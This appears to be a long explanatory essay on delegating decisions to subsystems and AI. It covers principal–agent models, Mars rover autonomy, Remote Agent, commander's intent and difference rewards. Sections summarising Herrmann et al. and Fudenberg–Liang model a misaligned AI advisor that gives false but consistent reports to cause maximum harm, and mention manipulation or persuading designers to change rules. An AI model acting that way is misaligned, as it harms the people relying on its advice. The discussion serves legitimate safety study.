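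A controller may keep the right to decide while a subsystem effectively makes the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss can overrule a subordinate, but if the subordinate knows much more than she does and their interests aren't too far apart, her best course is to approve whatever the subordinate proposes.

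In their model a boss and a subordinate face several projects that look identical at first. Some are so bad that picking one at random is worse than doing nothing. With effort, the boss has a probability *P* of learning what each project is worth and the subordinate has a probability *e*. If the boss learns, she picks her favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate learns, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. It is worth *cB* to her on average, where *c* is between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she expects

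*P*·*B* + (1 − *P*)·*e*·*c*·*B*

The subordinate's effort benefits him most when the boss stays uninformed, so the more she investigates, the less effort he makes. Suppose *B* = 1, *c* = 0.8, and his effort is *e* = 1 − *P*, where *P* is her chance of learning the answer. If *P* is 50%, her expected payoff is 0.70. If she cuts *P* to 20%, he works harder and her expected payoff rises to 0.712, while she does much less work herself.

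Overload moves real authority down to subordinates for the same reason. A boss with many subordinates can investigate less of what each one proposes, so she approves more of it unexamined. Her subordinates can believe that she won't interfere, because she is too busy to do so. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation in their model is always overloaded, in the sense that hiring the last subordinate would lose money if it did not change how the others behaved.

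Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the subordinate proposes a product that will become obsolete after a fixed time, and every day the boss spends checking is a day without sales. If her chance of finding the best alternative is a constant *h* per day, and we ignore interest, she should stop checking once the remaining time falls to

*c*/((1 − *c*)·*h*)

With *c* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.1, that is 40 days. She would check a product with a life of 100 days for up to 60 days before approving it, and immediately approve one with a life of 40 days or less. A slow channel makes every decision more urgent in this sense, because some of the available time passes before the controller knows anything.

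The argument about effort applies only to a subordinate who finds work unpleasant, so it doesn't apply to a rover's navigation software, which works the same however often it is overruled. The arguments about overload and urgency apply whenever the controller lacks the time to learn the relevant facts. An engineer who must approve a thousand requests a day has real authority over only the few she has time to examine, even though she has formal authority over them all.

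Aghion and Tirole also describe *contingent delegation*, which falls between full control and full delegation. The subordinate starts work without permission, and the boss may stop it later, though stopping it causes some loss. She intervenes only when the harm from the work exceeds that loss. Over a slow channel, the loss from reversal will often grow while the controller waits for news, so this arrangement suits actions that can be undone with little loss.

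### A controller that is reachable some of the time

Most controllers are available only some of the time, and Arve and Honryo extended the standard example to cover this. After observing *θ*, the subsystem can take a permitted action or try to contact the controller, who is available with probability *α*. If the subsystem reaches the controller, it reveals *θ* with evidence it cannot fake, and the controller picks the action. If the attempt fails, the subsystem must choose from the permitted actions.

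Suppose the rover may drill to 0.9. If *θ* is 0.95, the limit holds it to 0.9, and the engineers would let it go to 0.95, so it calls. If *θ* is 0.85, it can already drill to 0.9, and the engineers would hold it to 0.85, so it keeps quiet. The rover calls only when *θ* is above its limit. A lower limit makes it call more often, which helps the engineers when they are there to answer and hurts them when they aren't. The best limit is

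1 − *b*/√(1 − *α*)

with a slightly different formula when contact is almost certain. For *b* = 0.1 it gives these results:

| Chance of reaching the engineers | Deepest hole allowed without contact | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.0087 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.0080 |
| 96% | 0.50 | 0.0060 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.0028 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The easier it is to reach the controller, the less discretion the subsystem should have. A designer should therefore base the subsystem's discretion on the communication link it will have in operation, and widen that discretion before a period without contact.

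Raising the chance of contact from zero to 75% removes only 8% of the loss, so most of the benefit comes from raising it further. Arve and Honryo conclude that a controller with two identical subsystems, and time to answer only one, should always answer the same one and let the other act on its own within generous limits. At *b* = 0.1, this gives a combined loss of 0.0087, compared with 0.0168 if each subsystem has a 50% chance of an answer.

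Arve and Honryo assume that a failed call is free, whereas a rover waiting for an answer loses driving time. They also assume that the subsystem can withhold evidence but not forge it. In their main model without limits on availability, the decision after a call is a compromise between the two sides. The possibility of a call then always prevents delegation, even when the controller would have preferred to delegate. At *b* = 0.1, the controller would prefer to delegate only if the subsystem had more than 93% of the weight in the compromise.

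### When nobody knows the bias

So far, the engineers have needed to know *b* to set the limit, and a designer rarely would. Some uncertainty about *b* adds little or nothing to the expected loss. If the engineers know that the rover is 10 centimetres out but not in which direction, they can add a minimum depth of 0.1 to the maximum of 0.9. The minimum never constrains a rover that drills too deep, and the maximum never constrains one that drills too shallow, so the expected loss is 0.0087 either way. If the bias is upwards and equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the best maximum is about 0.78, which gives an expected loss of 0.033, compared with 0.031 if the engineers could find out which it was.

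Limiting the wrong thing is much worse. Suppose the engineers set only a maximum depth, but the rover drills 0.4 metres too shallow, or not at all where the best depth is less than 0.4 metres. The limit then has no effect, and the expected loss of about 0.117 is higher than if the engineers had ignored the rover and drilled to half a metre. Nor can any limit on depth stop a rover that also sets the drill's speed from ruining the bit. The model includes only one action and one kind of loss, so anyone who uses it has already listed the possible harms.

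In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) also criticize the classic models for assuming a known bias that AI systems are unlikely to have. In their model, a person deciding whether to delegate is uncertain about the AI system's beliefs, values and *reach* (the options open to it).

They first ask when a person should be willing to let an AI system make every possible decision for her. If the system shares her values, the condition, from earlier work by Dorst and others, is that whenever she learns that the system expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must come to expect at least *t* herself. If its values may differ, the condition is stricter. On learning exactly what the system believes and values, she would have to agree with its ranking of every pair of options. If she still ranked one pair the other way, she could not be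 willing to delegate every decision, because the system would choose wrongly between those two options when nothing else was at stake.

Over a narrower set of decisions, the two can disagree a good deal. Suppose a person thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that costs *x* and pays 1 if it rains. Her AI system always puts the chance at either 60% or 40%, but these forecasts are far too cautious, because it always rains after the higher one and never after the lower one. If *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6, the system accepts exactly the bets that win. At any other price it does what she would have done anyway, so she should always let it choose. Yet at a price of 0.9, if she had seen the higher forecast, she would want the bet and the system would refuse it.

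A subsystem's wider range of options can matter more than whether its aims match the delegator's. In another of their examples, Alice can open any of three boxes, and Bob can open those and two better ones. They have the same beliefs and decide in the same way. If each box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages about 0.67 per box and Bob 1.9. She would gain by delegating to Bob even if he kept 1 for himself each time.

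Herrmann and colleagues propose a score for comparisons of this kind, but it can mislead as they define it. It adds the winnings when the agent accepts a winning gamble and subtracts them when the agent declines one, so wins count double. A gamble with equal chances of winning 3 and losing 4 loses money on average, yet accepting it has a higher expected score than declining it.

Herrmann and colleagues' larger conclusion, which does not depend on the score, is that delegating within a known context can be sensible despite misaligned values if the system is accurate enough or has good enough options. The difficulty is then to list the situations the system may face and estimate their probabilities. A system that can do more may also have harmful options, such as skilled manipulation, and a rare disaster can outweigh many small gains. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn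 by trial and error when to delegate, but only where the stakes are low. A broad aim is hard to treat as a known context because the subsystem will face choices that nobody listed beforehand.

### Limiting what an AI system can influence

*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) considers a designer who asks an AI system which patients to treat. The system may be misaligned, but the model assigns no probability to this. An aligned system reports the truth. A misaligned one also knows the truth and tries to do as much damage as possible, but its report must agree with facts the designer can check. The designer controls only which information about the patients the system may use.

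Suppose the designer knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. The designer treats a group if at least half of it seems to need treatment, so without the AI system, the designer treats no one and scores 0.

Now the designer lets the system use an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains everyone who needs treatment, the system reports this, and the average score is 0.4. In the worst case, the system reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. This matches what the designer knows, because two thirds of 60% is 40%. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6.

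A designer can limit the damage by letting the system influence only a few patients. If 25% of the population needs treatment and the attribute singles out just 1%, the system can cause at most that 1% to be wrongly treated. It cannot make the other 99% look worth treating, because even if everyone who needs treatment were in that group, only about a quarter of the group would need it. Each additional 1% the system can influence raises the best case by 0.01 and lowers the worst case by 0.01.

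This even exchange holds when fewer than a third or more than two thirds of a group need treatment. In between, the system can give false advice in more ways, and the exchange is worse for the designer. Fudenberg and Liang find that as designers worry more about the worst case, they should stop using the system for the clear-cut groups first and the most evenly balanced groups last, since good advice is worth most in the balanced groups.

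In a further version, the designer can limit how informative the attributes are. If no more than a third of patients need treatment, a designer who worries enough about the worst case should give the system no information, and one who puts enough weight on the best case should make the attributes as informative as possible. Designers in between should reveal attributes that identify patients who definitely need treatment and leave everyone else in one pool, so that the AI system can supply decisive evidence for treating someone but not against it.

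The model doesn't require the designer to know the system's bias, but it does require a complete list of the harms the system can cause. The worst outcome is a wrong treatment, which carries a loss of exactly 1. Not treating a patient is a safe default because it carries no loss. The system only gives advice, so it can affect only the patients whose attributes it sees. If it could persuade the designer to change the rules, or if one mistaken treatment could harm many people, the share of patients it could influence would no longer limit the damage.

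### Captains beyond reach

The British Navy in the age of sail could not list everything a captain might do or reach him for months at a time. A captain could grow rich from *prize money*, a share of the value of the ships he captured, so he had reason to chase merchant ships and avoid dangerous warships. *The British Navy Rules* (Allen 2002) argues that the Navy beat its opponents because its rules gave captains better incentives to fight, not because it had better ships or training.

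Some of those rules applied after the captain came home. Friedman explains in *History, Institutions and Economics* that a captain with a poor record could be left ashore on half pay with no chance of prizes. The navy promoted captains to admiral strictly by seniority, but it gave no fleet to weak captains who rose that far.

Other rules made a captain's conduct easier to judge. The Navy expected its fleets to fight in a line and to attack from the upwind side. In Allen's account, such rules could hinder the fighting, but they made it easy to spot a ship that hung back from the line and harder for a captain upwind of the enemy to slip away. The Navy accepted worse tactics to get better evidence of how its captains behaved. Holmström's model leaves out this tradeoff because its controller never learns afterwards what the subsystem knew.

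Farrell, a political scientist, objected that Allen treats the British navy's rules as an efficient design when many of them look like bargains among powerful men. His *Rum, Sodomy and the Nash* (2005) points to promotion through patronage, admirals who took a third of their captains' prize money, and gunpowder rations so small that captains had to buy their own powder. He acknowledges that much of his evidence comes from Patrick O'Brian's novels.

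Allen replied beneath the post that he had tested his theory as well as fitting it to the rules. It explained why privateers, licensed private raiders, had no such rules, why the Navy did not sell commissions as the Army did, and why the system declined in the nineteenth century. These comparisons are stronger evidence than a plausible story about each rule, but they have other explanations. One reader suggested that the Army sold commissions to keep the force most able to overthrow the government in the hands of people who benefited from the existing order. If so, the difference between the services is weak evidence of how hard it was to monitor officers.

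Another reader observed that British gunners aimed at hulls and French gunners at rigging, which would produce lopsided casualties under any system of pay. The same reader noted that British crews spent more time at sea and so had more practice. The economic historians O'Brien and Duran also question whether incentives, seamanship, technology and bravery come close to explaining the Navy's record. Allen makes a good case that the rules helped control captains whom nobody could supervise, but it is much less certain how many of the victories they account for.

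## From exact commands to broad aims in spacecraft and military practice

The Navy had to rely on its captains' judgement because orders could not reach them in time. Space agencies face similar gaps in contact, but a spacecraft can make only the decisions its engineers have designed it to make, and they have expanded that range in small steps. ECSS (2025), a standard from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization, sorts routine operations into four levels of autonomy.

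| Level | What the craft does |
| --- | --- |
| E1 | Follows commands from the ground in real time, with a few stored commands for safety |
| E2 | Runs a plan that people wrote on the ground, with each command stored for later execution |
| E3 | Adapts to events on board by running stored procedures |
| E4 | Receives goals and replans its own operations to meet them |

E2 is a list of commands, E3 resembles a conditional plan, and E4 begins with target states. One craft can work at several levels at once. For example, it can follow a fixed timetable while choosing its own path around rocks.

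A long silence does not by itself require E4. Under the standard, a deep-space craft should typically be able to keep working normally without contact for ten days plus the longest period when the Sun blocks the link. A long enough list of timed commands could cover that time if nothing unexpected happened. The higher levels become useful when the controller cannot predict how long a task will take or what the craft will find.

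ECSS also keeps formal authority on the ground at every level. Operators must be able to switch each autonomous function on or off, and the craft must report every significant action it takes by itself.

### Remote Agent takes control of Deep Space 1

In May 1999 NASA tried level E4 in deep space by letting a program called Remote Agent run the Deep Space 1 probe. NASA had launched the probe the year before to test risky new technology, including its ion engine. Operators gave Remote Agent goals instead of a timed list of commands. The goals included photographing asteroids for navigation during certain periods and running the engine between those periods.

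Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner took the goals for the next stretch of the mission and worked out a sequence of activities that obeyed the craft's constraints, leaving some start and end times flexible. The executive broke each activity into commands, sent them to the hardware and adjusted the timing as it went. The diagnosis program inferred each component's state by comparing sensor readings with a model of how the component should behave, and suggested a repair if something had failed. If no repair worked, the executive asked the planner for a new plan.

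The experiment began on 17 May. The team simulated a fault in which the camera would not switch off. Repeated commands had no effect, and the rest of the plan depended on it being off, so the planner produced a new plan in which the camera stayed on.

The next day, engineers saw that the ion engine was still running after the plan should have stopped it. Two processes in the executive were each waiting for the other. A signal was lost if one process sent it in the brief moment between the other process checking for it and starting to wait. Ground tests had never triggered the error, although in 1997 researchers had found one of the same kind in a different part of the executive.

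The engineers stopped Remote Agent and returned control to the ordinary flight software. They judged that the same timing was unlikely to recur, so they left the program unchanged and ran a new six-hour test on 21 May with three more simulated faults. Remote Agent reset an electronics unit that had stopped responding, ignored a sensor that gave false readings, and changed how it steered when a thruster stuck shut. By the end it had met all the experiment's objectives.

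Remote Agent failed because of a programming error. It had the right goals and enough information, so the failure was not a case of coordination loss or divergence. Such errors are harder to find in a program that chooses its own timing, because engineers cannot test every order in which events might occur.

A later planner did this kind of work for more than a decade on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite. The satellite's software could detect a volcanic eruption in one image and then schedule another image. But the satellite had already finished its main mission, and it orbited Earth, where operators could reach it far more easily than a probe in deep space.

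### Why a cautious timetable leaves a rover idle

Until October 2023, Mars rovers kept to timetables fixed on Earth. Parjan and Gaines (2024), in *In OBP We Trust*, explain that planners set the order and timing of each day's activities, and when the rover would sleep and warm its motors. The planners allowed extra time because they could not predict durations exactly, and an activity that ran too long might be cut off or delay something more important. Curiosity's activities took an average of 28% less time than planned. At that rate, a rover would use about 43 minutes of a one-hour slot and then wait 17 minutes for the next activity.

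Waiting also uses energy. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025), Perseverance loses power just by being awake, so it naps during the day to save its battery. The rover and its planners have the same goals, so the idle time is a coordination loss. It arises because the planners have to commit to a timetable before anyone knows how long the work will take.

Perseverance now carries an onboard planner. People on Earth still choose the activities, rank them, and set limits on time and energy. The planner then schedules the activities one at a time, highest priority first, giving each the first acceptable slot and never revising an earlier choice. This method can miss a better timetable, but it is fast enough for the 133-megahertz processor that the planner shares with the rover's other software. If an activity finishes early, the rover can start the next one or go to sleep. If a motor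 is still too cold, the rover can wait. It rebuilds the timetable about once an hour while awake, and whenever events depart far enough from the plan.

The team introduced this discretion in two stages. In the first, activities could start early or late and take more or less time, but their order stayed the same. A JPL presentation compares this timetable to an accordion. In the second, people on Earth could add optional activities for the rover to do only if it had time and energy to spare.

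Chien reports that the onboard planner had run 384 plans covering 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025. In an informal analysis of just over 300 days, the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to its assigned work. The team never had to return to fixed timetables, except when the Sun blocked communication. These are good results, though they don't measure how much of the old idle time the planner recovered. On the ECSS scale, this is mostly E3 with a little of E4, since the rover rearranges activities that people have chosen.

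### What the rover decides while it drives

Perseverance has more discretion when driving. Its navigation software looks up to 15 metres ahead, compares possible paths and checks the ground under each wheel, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025). The rover then steers around obstacles on its own, but it must respect the zones that people have marked.

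Curiosity covered about 6.2% of its distance autonomously, compared with about 90% for Perseverance by October 2024, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Perseverance's figure depends on what counts as autonomous. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) also puts it above 90%, but its breakdown to December 2025 shows that the rover chose its own way around obstacles for only 75% of the distance and followed a path sent from Earth for another 23%. By either measure, Perseverance steers itself far more than Curiosity did. On 19 June 2025, it drove 411.7 metres, a record for one day, and found its own way for 403 of them.

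People on Earth adjust this discretion as conditions change. At first they did not let the navigation software drive the rover up slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on a test rover's performance in pure sand. In spring 2024, the rover spent two months in terrain too steep or rocky for any autonomous driving. The engineers raised the limit after simulations showed that a higher one would be safe.

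The planners also gave the rover more discretion for a single drive. The rover measures wheel slip by tracking features in its images, but on one stretch in late 2024 the ground had so few visible features that the tracking kept failing, which stopped the rover on two drives. For the next drive, the planners turned off the automatic stop and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground was firm, and the rover's design allowed it to free itself even after its wheels had turned for 20 metres without moving it forward.

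More recently, engineers gave the rover a way to find its own position, which previously had to come from Earth. On 2 February 2026, it worked out where it was after a 159-metre drive by comparing its own images with an orbital map. It uses a commercial processor with faulty memory for this, so it accepts a position only if two separate calculations agree, normally to within 10 centimetres. This ability might have prevented the rover's stop between the two crater rims in March 2022. The rover's goal is as narrow as before, but it can pursue it for longer without help.

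Rovers can also choose what to study. Curiosity began using a program called AEGIS in 2016. Scientists set preferences for features such as size, shape and brightness, and AEGIS finds the rocks in a picture, ranks them by those preferences and points the rover's laser at the best one. Its developers reported in 2017 that it hit the kind of rock the scientists wanted 93% of the time, compared with an expected 24% if the rover had aimed blindly.

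### The AI-planned drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that a general-purpose AI model had planned. NASA says its Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to analyse orbital images and slope data. Claude identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples and set waypoints around them. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

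Claude did all of this on Earth. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending anything to Mars. On Mars, the rover's existing navigation software chose the exact path between waypoints, as it does on other drives. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows an animation that human planners use to see why the rover took one path rather than another.

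Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says that engineers reviewed Claude's plans and made minor changes, although NASA describes the route as made without input from human route planners. Ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, and the rover's drivers divided the route into smaller steps there. The engineers expect this use of Claude to halve route-planning time, but two drives are too few to confirm that.

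The experiment therefore automated part of the controller's job without giving the rover more discretion. People could still inspect the whole route and correct it before transmitting it from Earth.

### The difficulty of writing down what scientists want

A rover at level E4 needs goals that it can turn into its own plan. In *Pathogen*, Russino, Gaines and colleagues (2019) tested one way to write such goals. Operators gave each goal a priority and a number of points. A higher-priority goal beat any combination of lower-priority ones, and goals of equal priority competed on points. Operators could also reward combinations. For example, the rover might earn 10 points for its first three pictures of layered rock, then 2 each for the fourth and fifth. A sixth would earn nothing, so the rover would do something else.

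In one simulation, the planner had two days and more targets than it could reach. When Russino and colleagues added a target worth 200 points, the planner dropped one worth 100 to make room. Scientists then used the system with a rover in a simulated survey of a test site at JPL. The survey took 80% fewer days and covered 267% more locations, but this preliminary result comes from a single trial, and the designers treated the site as eight times larger than it was.

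Assigning points requires scientists to say in advance what each result is worth. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, doubt that they can. They interviewed ten people who helped run Curiosity, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. The operators said that scientists start with a rough idea of what they want and refine it as new data arrive, engineers explain what is possible, and colleagues argue for other observations. Several people spent much of their time translating between scientists and engineers, in roles the missions created only after operations had begun.

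Chan and colleagues conclude that designers of autonomous planners often assume a finished statement of intent that does not exist. With a more independent rover, scientists would also have to say what they want in situations that nobody has seen yet. The study included only ten people, nine of them from JPL, so it cannot show how common the problem is. But its account fits how Perseverance's planner works. People still settle most of their disagreements before sending the list of activities, and the rover needs only the result.

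### Commander's intent

Armies also have to give orders for situations nobody has seen yet. A *commander's intent* is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the situation it should bring about. The accompanying orders set limits such as boundaries, deadlines and rules on the use of force. Suppose a company has orders to capture a bridge so that a larger force can cross the river. If the bridge has collapsed, a captain who knows the order's purpose can look for another crossing.

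Nelson gave his captains a guide of this kind before Trafalgar in 1805. He wrote that if they could not see or understand his signals, they could not go far wrong by placing their ships alongside an enemy's. This short instruction worked partly because he had already explained his plan to them in person and they had spent their careers learning to fight at sea, so it did not need to cover either.

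Such preparation does not guarantee that subordinates will understand their commander's intent. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and researcher, asked battalion commanders to write orders for their company commanders. He then told the company commanders that the situation had changed, and compared their decisions with what their battalion commanders would have wanted. In a 2000 *Military Review* article, he reported that the two matched only 34% of the time. A decision that differs from the commander's may still be a good one, and officers may act differently in battle than in a planning exercise. Even so, written intent often failed to convey what the commanders wanted, although the officers shared an army, a doctrine and an objective.

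This suggests that stated intent works best when people have trained together, could ask questions, and know enough to fill in what the order omits. A machine would need some substitute for that background. Gross, Briggs and colleagues made a similar point in 2002 in *Advances in Robotic, Human, and Autonomous Systems for Missions of Space Exploration*, writing that a robot would have to know both the task and the people it works with to resolve ambiguities in instructions for a whole mission.

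A controller may also give narrow instructions to a subsystem that could handle broad ones. In July 2002, Gross and colleagues had two geologists in California explore the area around an Arctic crater by e-mail, with a person on an all-terrain vehicle standing in for an advanced rover. The geologists could have given this person general instructions, but they fell into a rigid plan like those of earlier robotic missions. Gross and colleagues attributed this to navigation trouble, a lack of continuous images, little preparation and habits from past missions.

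### What has kept the goals narrow

Space agencies have so far given distant machines fairly narrow goals. Remote Agent had a list of pictures to take and periods of thrust to complete. Perseverance reaches waypoints and fits chosen activities into its day, and AEGIS looks for rocks that match a description. None of these goals is nearly as broad as finding out whether a delta ever supported life.

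Verification has often been the immediate limit on delegation. If a rover revises its timetable ten times in a ten-hour day and each revision has three possible outcomes, the day can unfold in 3^10, or 59,049, ways. The Perseverance team's simulator runs six times faster than real time, but it would need about 11 years to run them all in sequence. The team instead broke the planner's behaviour into 154 requirements and tested those in 32 groups, using many real plans from earlier in the mission. It also rejected a feature that would have let the planner adapt to its own computing time, because the gain did not justify the extra complexity and testing.

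When engineers updated Perseverance's driving software in August 2025, they left some new features switched off because they had not finished testing them. The test rover on Earth was missing some of its wheel motors, which the team had removed to study how long such motors last.

The consequences of failure largely determine how much testing a mission needs. Nobody can repair a rover on Mars, and the Spirit rover never moved again after it drove into a sand trap in 2009. Perseverance's managers are especially cautious because the rover may have to deliver its samples to a future lander. Maimone and colleagues report that Curiosity's team sent a small software fix about every 9 months in the mission's first ten years, while Perseverance's team has sent one about every 30 months. NASA tried giving broader goals to Deep Space 1, which it had built to take risks, and to a satellite that had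 completed its main mission.

Even if testing were easy and failure did little harm, a system's competence would still limit how broad an aim it could be given. The Perseverance rover still relies on people to spot soft sand, and its planner cannot judge the value of a discovery. More capable AI models might remove some of these limits, but scientists would still have to explain what they want, and current evidence suggests they often work that out only as the results come in.

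## Designing local objectives that serve the whole system

Scientists who know exactly what they want from a mission still face a problem if they send a hundred rovers instead of one. A score for the whole mission does not specify what each rover should do, and rovers that each seek the best rocks they can find will get in one another's way. The designer has to give each rover its own reward, chosen so that the group does well when each rover pursues its own.

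In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) surveyed this problem for large groups of machines with little or no central communication. Each machine uses *reinforcement learning*, which means it tries actions and comes to favour the ones that bring more reward. The designer sets those rewards, so Wolpert and Tumer asked which ones to choose.

### Factored and learnable rewards

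Their answer has two requirements. A reward is *factored* if a subsystem that changes only its own action can raise its reward only by raising the system objective. Write *z* for the actions of all the subsystems together, *G*(*z*) for the system objective and *g*ᵢ(*z*) for the reward of subsystem *i*. The reward is factored if, for any *z* and *z*′ that differ only in what *i* does,

*g*ᵢ(*z*) ≥ *g*ᵢ(*z*′) exactly when *G*(*z*) ≥ *G*(*z*′)

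Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, warn that it is not enough to ensure that any change that benefits every subsystem also benefits the system. Dividing the system's total reward among the subsystems meets this condition, since the total must grow if every share does. But one subsystem can still enlarge its own share by shrinking the total, and if they all do this, they all end up with less.

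A subsystem's reward is *learnable* if it depends mainly on that subsystem's own action. Wolpert and colleagues measure learnability as the change in the reward when the subsystem acts differently, divided by the change when the other subsystems act differently.

Giving every subsystem the system objective is factored, but in a large system that objective is hard to learn from. Suppose one of a rover's two possible actions adds 1 more to the mission's total than the other. The other rovers are experimenting too, so each one's contribution varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of 1. With 10 other rovers, our rover has to try each action 80 times to estimate the difference between the actions to within a standard error of 0.5. With 1,000 others, it has to try each action 8,000 times, and by then the others will have changed their behaviour. *Time-Extended Payoffs for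 Collectives of Autonomous Agents* (Tumer and Agogino, 2002) compares this with stock options, which motivate people better in a small company than in a large one, where employees can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

### The difference reward

The *difference reward* keeps the system objective but subtracts most of what the other subsystems contribute:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z* with *i*'s action replaced by a fixed default)

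The default is often to do nothing, in which case *D*ᵢ is what the system gains from having *i*. Wolpert and colleagues named it the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

The proof that it is factored takes two lines. Hold the other subsystems' actions fixed and let *i* switch from action *a* to action *a*′. The subtracted term does not contain *i*'s action, so it cancels:

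*D*ᵢ(*a*′) − *D*ᵢ(*a*) = *G*(*a*′) − *G*(*a*)

Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that the same argument works for any reward equal to *G* minus something *i*'s action cannot affect. The subtraction also makes the reward easier to learn from. If the rovers' contributions add up, the subtraction removes all the noise from the other rovers, so our rover could compare its two actions after trying each once.

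Suppose two rovers can each visit one of two rocks. One rock is worth 10 and the other 6, and each rock counts only once, even if both rovers visit it. Rover 1 has gone to the rock worth 10, and rover 2 has to choose.

| Rover 2 goes to | Total for the mission | Rover 2's reward if it gets credit for whatever it observes | Rover 2's difference reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rock worth 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |
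| The rock worth 6 | 16 | 6 | 16 − 10 = 6 |

In a simple example, two rovers can each observe one of two rocks, worth 10 and 6 points to the mission, and a second observation of the same rock adds nothing. If each rover gets credit for whatever it observes, both choose the 10-point rock and the mission scores 10. A difference reward instead gives each rover the mission's score minus what the score would have been without that rover. If rover 1 is at the 10-point rock, rover 2 gets 0 for joining it and 6 for observing the other rock, so it chooses the other rock and the mission scores 16.

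In a task with several steps, the difference reward may cancel credit that it gave earlier. Tumer and Agogino describe a rover that picks up a token worth 10 just before a second rover would have reached it. The first rover earns 10 at that step and loses 10 at the next, because the second rover would have had the token by then. Its total is 0, which is what it added to the team's result.

The guarantee from factored objectives holds only when one subsystem changes its action at a time. If both rovers start at the better rock, each has a reason to leave, but if they leave together, they meet at the other rock and the mission scores 6. A rule agreed in advance would prevent this, as one did for the rovers choosing starting times.

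Tasks that need several subsystems at once are harder. Say two rovers are each examining a pebble worth 1, and a nearby boulder is worth 20 but takes both rovers to turn over. A rover that goes to the boulder alone lowers the total from 2 to 1 and its own difference reward from 1 to 0, so both stay with their pebbles. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, mentions a 2016 remedy called D++, which adds imaginary copies of a subsystem and measures how the team's score changes. Adding one imaginary copy of a rover waiting at the boulder would raise the score by 20, so the reward can draw a rover there before its partner arrives.

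### An experiment with a crowded bar

Wolpert and colleagues tested three reward functions on a version of the El Farol bar problem, a puzzle about crowding that the economist Brian Arthur published in 1994. Each of 168 agents picks one of seven nights a week to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors is worth *x*·e^(−*x*/6), which is highest when six agents come, and the system objective is the sum of these values over the seven nights. Each agent estimates the reward for each night using only its own past rewards. It usually picks a night that has given it high rewards, with random variation that fades over time.

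The simulations compared three rewards for each agent: an equal share of the value of its night, the total for the week, and the difference reward. The results are averages over 50 runs. With the weekly total, the agents reached the best possible outcome, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. With equal shares, the outcome got worse as the agents learned. In a typical run, the bar's weekly score after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the difference reward, 6.01 with the weekly total and 3.25 with equal shares.

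Suppose six agents are coming on Tuesday, which makes the night worth 2.21. If a seventh joins them, the night's value falls to 2.18. An equal share would give the seventh agent 0.31 even though it lowered the value, whereas its difference reward would be −0.03.

All three groups used the same learning settings, which may not have suited them equally well, but this seems unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap. The difference reward also outperformed the shared reward in bin packing, so its advantage isn't limited to the bar-crowding problem. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari gave each of 20 items an agent that chose its bin. After 200 steps, agents with the difference reward were using 3.5 bins on average, while agents with the shared reward were using 7.8.

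In the best outcome for the bar, six agents came on each of six nights and the remaining 132 all came on the seventh. This maximises the objective because overcrowding one night keeps attendance optimal on the other six. A designer who cared about the 132 would have to change the system objective *G* itself, since a factored reward serves whatever objective it is built from, including a bad proxy.

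### Choosing the default action

Any fixed default makes the reward factored, but some defaults make it much easier to learn from. Tumer and Agogino simulated 40 rovers collecting tokens on a 20-by-20 grid, with the most valuable tokens in one corner. When each rover was rewarded for whatever it collected, they all headed for the corner and did worse than rovers moving at random. Rewarding every rover with the shared total worked only slightly better. A difference reward that removed the rover altogether worked very well, but using an average of the rover's possible moves as the default worked best, and its lead was clearer with 100 rovers.

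Averaging mattered even more in Tumer and Wolpert's tests, in which up to 1,000 agents each decided whether to include one faulty sensor in a group so that the sensors' errors would cancel out. Larger collections offer more ways to cancel errors, but the agents exploited this only when each agent's reward subtracted the average over its own possible choices. When the reward used a fixed default instead, performance improved no faster as collections grew than it did when agents chose at random.

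A steering angle or a throttle setting may have no obvious "do nothing" value. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes drawing the default at random from the actions the agent has already taken, so that the default changes as the agent learns. The agent's current action still does not affect the draw, so the two-line proof still applies. But the reward depends on a learned estimate of *G*, so errors in that estimate can make the reward inaccurate.

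### What a subsystem needs to know to compute its reward

Someone has to work out what would have happened without subsystem *i*, which can take more information than the channel can carry. The bar example is an easy case because an agent needs only the attendance on the night it went, whereas calculating the shared total requires the attendance on all seven nights.

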